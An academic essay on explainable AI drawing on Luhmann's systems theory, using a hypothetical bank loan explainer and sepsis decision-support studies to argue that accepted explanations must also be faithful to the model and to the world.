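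They reject a common argument that language models cannot produce meaning because they cannot compare their words with the real world. Operational closure prevents minds and societies from doing that too. They still agree with Keenan and Sokol about understanding. They argue that a language model cannot yet apply the distinction between itself and its environment to its own operations, which Luhmann called re-entry, so it cannot reflect on what it is doing. They criticise theorists who call ChatGPT autopoietic without showing that it can do this. But their own argument is conceptual, and they offer no test to distinguish a model that reflects on its limits from one that repeats how people talk about theirs.

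The applicant may not need an answer to this question. She can distinguish the information from the utterance in a chatbot's sentence just as she can in a printed letter from the bank, and for Luhmann that completes the communication, whether or not the machine understands anything. Keenan and Sokol accept something similar when they adopt the sociologist Elena Esposito's term "artificial communication" for people's dealings with algorithms that do not think. The machine's lack of understanding matters more when the applicant replies. If a loan officer reads her objection, or the bank has a procedure for acting on it, she is communicating with the bank through the chatbot. Otherwise her objection does not reach the bank, even if the chatbot answers sensibly.

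## Whether an accepted explanation must also be true

### Success as acceptance

A chatbot's sentence need not be true to complete a communication. Keenan and Sokol follow Luhmann in calling a communication successful when others accept it as a basis for further communication, which does not require accurate understanding. They write that all communication can be regarded as "productive misunderstanding", because people keep a conversation going by clarifying and correcting what they got wrong.

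Here, accepting an explanation means only that the applicant uses it to take the matter further, for instance by quoting it in a complaint. She need not agree with the refusal. An explainer fails when its output prompts no further communication.

By this test, a false explanation that convinces everyone is a success. Suppose the bank's model is opaque and subtracts one and a half times a person's debt from their income. Full-time workers need a result of at least £12,000, but part-time workers, like the applicant, need £15,000. A post-hoc explainer makes copies of her application, changing her income and debts but not her working hours, and fits a simple formula to the results. According to this formula, the bank lends to anyone who reaches £15,000. The formula predicts the model's output correctly for every copy, but it is false, because the applicant reached £12,000 and a full-time worker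 with the same income and debts would have got the loan. She believes the explanation and starts saving, the credit officer files it, and the complaints department closes the case.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what the model actually does. For a formula *g* that is meant to describe a model *f*, one simple measure is the share of applications on which the two agree:

*F* = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*g*(*xᵢ*) = *f*(*xᵢ*)]

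*F* is 100% on the altered copies of her application but lower across all the bank's applicants. If 80% of them work full time and a tenth of those fall between £12,000 and £15,000, the formula is wrong for 8% of applicants and *F* is 92%. Either figure would look good in a report to the bank's managers, but all the errors concern full-time workers, and they hide the one fact that would give the applicant grounds for a complaint.

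An accepted explanation can also be rejected later. ChatGPT told the American lawyers that a court case was real, and they relied on it in court. The judge found that the case did not exist and fined them. Keenan and Sokol could say that the chatbot's answer succeeded with the lawyers but failed in the legal system, which has its own tests. That description is fair, but it is little comfort to the applicant, because no court will examine her explanation unless someone first suspects that it is wrong.

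Keenan and Sokol could also reply that "success" only describes what happens, and that a convincing lie is successful communication too. But they make successful communication the designer's goal. A bank that pursued only this goal would have no reason to replace the false formula with a true one, so the goal needs a further requirement.

### Giving reasons without showing the workings

Esposito (2023), in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, argues that people ask more of machines than of one another. When a branch manager asks a loan officer why she refused someone, the officer gives reasons. Nobody examines her neurons, and her reasons may be quite different from the process that led to her decision. Esposito adopts Luhmann's view of explanations as "reformulations" that make it easier for the other person to continue. What counts as a good reason depends on the setting, and she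 cites the sociologist Charles Tilly, who distinguished conventions, stories, codes and technical accounts.

On this view, post-hoc explainers, like people, produce reasons suited to whoever is asking, usually from different information than the model used. Esposito thinks designers can avoid the trade-off many researchers see between a model's performance and its transparency, because an explanation produced afterwards places no limits on the model. She also finds support in European data protection law, which entitles people to contest certain automated decisions. Under the official guidelines, companies should give reasons but need not disclose the full algorithm.

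A case from medicine supports her comparison with people. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) describes nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell which infants were developing life-threatening infections without seeing blood test results, but could not explain how. Researchers went through individual incidents with them and worked out which signs they had relied on. Some were the opposite of the signs that matter in adults. This after-the-fact explanation was useful although nobody had access to the nurses' brains. But before anyone taught the signs to new staff, the researchers validated them in other hospitals rather than relying on the nurses' agreement alone.

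An explanation can be true without making the model transparent. "You would have got the loan if you worked full time" is true, though it reveals nothing about the inside of the bank's model. Esposito makes a good case that explanations can do without transparency, but her argument does not show that they can be false. Her own aims seem to require truth, since she wants explanations to let people "explore, verify, contest" what a machine has done. The applicant cannot contest the rule about part-time work if the explanation conceals it. To serve these aims, an explanation may leave out the model's workings, but it has to describe the model's behaviour correctly, at least where someone might have grounds to object.

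### Building a model that needs no separate explanation

By contrast, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that designers should build interpretable models from the start rather than explain opaque ones. In her view, explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm to society.

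The loan example shows the appeal of her position. If the bank used a scorecard, one line would show that part-time applicants need £3,000 more, and the applicant's lawyer would find it within minutes. The scorecard cannot misstate the model because it is the model, whereas a simple formula fitted to an opaque model could. If the formula gave the same result as the model for every possible application, the bank could use the formula instead. If the results differ for some applications, the formula is a false account of how the bank treats those applicants.

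This argument is weaker against explanations that claim less. A counterfactual such as "you would have been approved with an income of £33,000" is about a single altered application, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running that application. It is true even in the example above, where the bank's false statement was the general rule. Rudin's objection therefore applies most clearly to explainers that give a simplified account of a model's overall reasoning. A bank that must use an opaque model could reduce the risk by making only claims it can test.

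How much performance would be lost by following Rudin's advice depends on how well interpretable models predict. Sokol and colleagues point out that simple transparent models can do as well as complex ones or better in changeable, unpredictable settings, and give the prediction of heart attacks as an example. This will not hold for every task, but where it does, the choice between performance and transparency that Esposito wants to avoid does not arise.

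An interpretable model also does not solve the problem of understanding. The applicant who borrowed money for a car misread a true statement, and she could misread a scorecard in the same way. Sokol accepted this in a 2023 paper with Julia Vogt, where they called transparency necessary but insufficient for comprehension.

### Where Keenan and Sokol stand

Keenan and Sokol take their account of communication from Luhmann and Esposito, and quote Esposito's remark that algorithms can be "explainable without being understandable". They also hold that no output has one true explanation, only a range of possible selections. Yet they share Rudin's worry that post-hoc methods often cannot guarantee correctness and so may mislead people. Crediting Rudin, they also allow that society may have to prohibit automated decisions when it is legally or politically essential that people understand them.

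Keenan and Sokol can reject the search for a single best explanation without giving up on accuracy, because an output can have many true explanations and still have false ones. The applicant's income, debts and hours each give a true explanation of why she was refused, but the claim that everyone needs £15,000 is false. Keenan and Sokol would have done well to make this point when they defined success as acceptance.

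Sokol's more recent work gives accuracy more weight. Sokol and colleagues warn that post-hoc explanations may not reflect a model's true behaviour and are therefore unacceptable in some safety-critical uses. They base this warning on how the methods work and do not measure how often explanations misrepresent a model. They also want people to judge AI by its reliability and robustness, because they consider trust the wrong concept for technology.

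Esposito differs most from Keenan and Sokol over what happens after someone has understood an explanation. She ends her paper by noting that a person can make sense of an explanation and still use the result badly. She calls this question completely open, cites Keenan and Sokol on it, and places it outside explainable AI. Keenan and Sokol consider it central to the problem, because the same explanation can help a court reach a fair decision or help a company avoid one.

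### True to the model but not to the world

An explanation can describe a model perfectly and still mislead people about what they care about. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that a model's opacity is often a smaller obstacle to understanding than link uncertainty, her term for a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent. Even if the bank published its full scorecard, nobody could tell from it whether part-time workers are really less likely to repay. Keenan and Sokol want explainers to report this kind of uncertainty.

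Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The current criteria for children require organ dysfunction together with a confirmed or suspected infection. According to Sokol and colleagues, researchers count an infection as suspected if a doctor has ordered a microbiological test, and doctors are known to order too many. A model trained on records labelled this way may partly learn to predict what doctors suspect. A faithful explanation of the model would then list the factors that lead doctors to order tests, and a doctor reading it would naturally take them for signs of disease.

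Checking an explanation therefore means checking both whether it is faithful to the model and whether the model is right. The second check needs evidence from outside the model, such as what later happened to the patients. An explainer cannot supply this evidence, but it could show the doctor how the training data defined sepsis.

### Who benefits from an accepted explanation

Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck and colleagues argued in 2022 that post-hoc explanations fail to achieve their purpose when the people giving and receiving them have opposed interests. The bank in the example could choose which details to vary. By leaving working hours unchanged, it obtained a formula that passed every test it ran but omitted the rule most likely to get it into trouble. The applicant's lawyer would have varied the hours first. Keenan and Sokol conclude that picking the most truthful explainer is not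 enough to settle a legal dispute over an automated decision. One practical response would be to let the lawyer or a court-appointed expert test the model directly, so that the court also hears an explanation the bank did not choose.

Keenan and Sokol also worry that explanations could become too acceptable. Luhmann used the term success medium for a shared symbol that makes people more likely to accept a communication. In law the symbol is justice, which has no agreed definition but takes a concrete form in hearings and procedures. Someone who loses a case will usually accept the result if the court followed the rules. In science the symbol is truth, which takes forms such as experimental results. Keenan and Sokol suggest that explanation could become another success medium, so that people accept an automated decision because it comes with an explanation.

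Explanation could then displace justice or truth. A refused applicant might get a clear letter instead of the hearing she would once have had, and a hospital might adopt a model because its charts make sense to doctors, without testing it on patients. Keenan and Sokol offer this as a hypothesis and do not document a case. It is plausible for organisations that have to justify many decisions, since a letter is much cheaper than a hearing.

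Explaining a decision also differs from being accountable for it. An explanation may help a court decide whether the bank owes the applicant something, but it is not itself a remedy. Keenan and Sokol ask to whom a decision-maker is accountable and on what terms, and they warn that explanations can strengthen the authority of whoever owns the system by making the owner appear accountable. The bank's false formula did this by making the refusal look as though someone had examined it.

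Organisations complicate the matter because what they communicate can differ from what their members think. A credit officer may privately doubt the model, but once he has followed the procedure and signed the form, the bank has a decision it can act on. Luhmann described organisations as systems that connect one decision to the next and absorb uncertainty as they do so. AI explanations may therefore become acceptable through accreditation schemes, insurance or review boards. Keenan and Sokol think something like this is arguably happening already, as companies bring AI systems to market without understanding how they work.

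This view of organisations changed what they thought of the "human in the loop", the person whom many policies require to oversee an automated decision. In the first version of their paper, Keenan and Sokol wrote that this person "may prove to be a necessary focal point" for organisational responsibility, though they observed that an accountable person may not have consciously made the decision. When they revised the paper, they kept this premise but drew a harsher conclusion from it. They objected that the focal-point idea confuses a person's consciousness with an organisation's procedures, and that organisations spread responsibility in ways that "actively avoid individual decision-makers".

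The later view is convincing for an officer who has to sign two hundred refusals a day. It is less convincing for an officer who has the time and records to investigate a refusal and the authority to reverse it. Whether a human in the loop makes a difference depends on which of these jobs the organisation has given the officer.

### Sepsis care as a test case

The third version of the paper applies these ideas to a healthcare case study. Keenan and Sokol draw on Madeleine Clare Elish's research on Sepsis Watch, a tool that warns hospital staff of patients at risk of sepsis, and on a 2023 study by Venkatesh Sivaraman, Leigh Bukowski and colleagues, in which intensive care clinicians saw an AI system's treatment recommendations for sepsis. The clinicians did not simply accept or reject the recommendations, and often treated them as something to negotiate with. Acceptance in a hospital can therefore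 be partial, and a recommendation that a doctor follows in part may have succeeded in Luhmann's sense while failing in the designer's.

Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) took the research further in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*. They began much as Keenan and Sokol advise, by finding out how people currently make the decision. Two of the researchers joined six intensive care teams in four hospitals on their morning rounds. They found that guidelines largely settle the first response to suspected sepsis, but that doctors differ widely over how much fluid to give and when to withdraw treatments. One clinician called a specialised unit "an evidence-free zone". The clinicians most wanted help with these later decisions.

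The researchers then built a tool from the records of 30,398 patients. For each new patient, it found the 100 most similar earlier ones and used them to produce what Sivaraman and colleagues call reasoning cues. A cue might show an unusual feature of the case, how often doctors had chosen a certain treatment, or whether patients who received it had fared differently. Twenty-five doctors in specialist training thought aloud while deciding how to treat four real cases, three with some form of AI support and one without.

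The cues changed what the doctors considered. In one case, a man in his seventies was probably carrying too much fluid. Every version of the tool mentioned diuretics, which remove fluid, and 12 of the 19 doctors who saw it considered giving them, compared with one of the six without AI. Nine of the 12 prescribed them. In another case, the tool showed a woman's history of heart valve disease, which seemed to count against giving her more fluid. This helped lead four of the five doctors who saw it to look further, conclude that the problem had resolved, and become more willing to give fluid.

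Other reactions show why acceptance is a poor guide to truth. Sivaraman and colleagues found that mentioning a treatment could lead a doctor to consider it, whatever else the tool reported about it. All six doctors who saw a direct recommendation for the man with too much fluid accepted it, but it matched what most participants thought anyway. When a recommendation surprised them, some doctors came up with their own medical justification for it and then followed the recommendation. The exercise gave them no way to check whether this explanation was correct. The researchers studied how doctors reasoned about cases without one agreed answer, so their results show that the cues influenced decisions but not that they improved them.

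The cues avoid part of the faithfulness problem because they are not meant to describe how a model reached a conclusion. "Very few doctors did this for similar patients" is a claim about past patients, which a hospital can check against its records. But the model determines which patients count as similar, so a doctor still depends on a measure of similarity she cannot see, much as the loan applicant depended on the bank's measure of distance.

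Sokol and colleagues argue for this kind of support on more general grounds. They want AI to help doctors compare possible futures for a patient, notice evidence that contradicts a first impression, and revise their beliefs as new results arrive. A model that only classifies a patient's present state can miss whether the patient is recovering or getting worse, because it makes the same prediction for any two patients whose measurements coincide at that moment. Doctors also keep responsibility for the decision if a tool only adds evidence. In Keenan and Sokol's terms, the tool's output then enters medicine through reasoning that doctors already know how to question.

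Blood tests and MRI scans suggest how a hospital might rely on AI without explaining every output. Few doctors could describe the chemistry or signal processing behind them in detail. Sokol and colleagues point out that doctors can still use the results safely because manufacturers, regulators and trained technicians are responsible for making sure the equipment works. Sokol and colleagues cite Keenan and Sokol for the idea that organisations let one group treat another's work as a black box. The comparison also helps to explain why they still favour interpretable models. A blood test is a black box only to the doctor, because a specialist can investigate it and find out what went wrong.

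The comparison is weaker where people dispute what is being measured. A laboratory can calibrate a blood glucose machine with samples of known concentration, but nobody has a reference sample for sepsis, whose definition depends partly on what doctors suspect. A model that warns of sepsis can also become less accurate as patients and treatments change. A regulator could certify that the model is stable and its explanations are faithful, but would still have to follow patients over time to learn whether its warnings are right.
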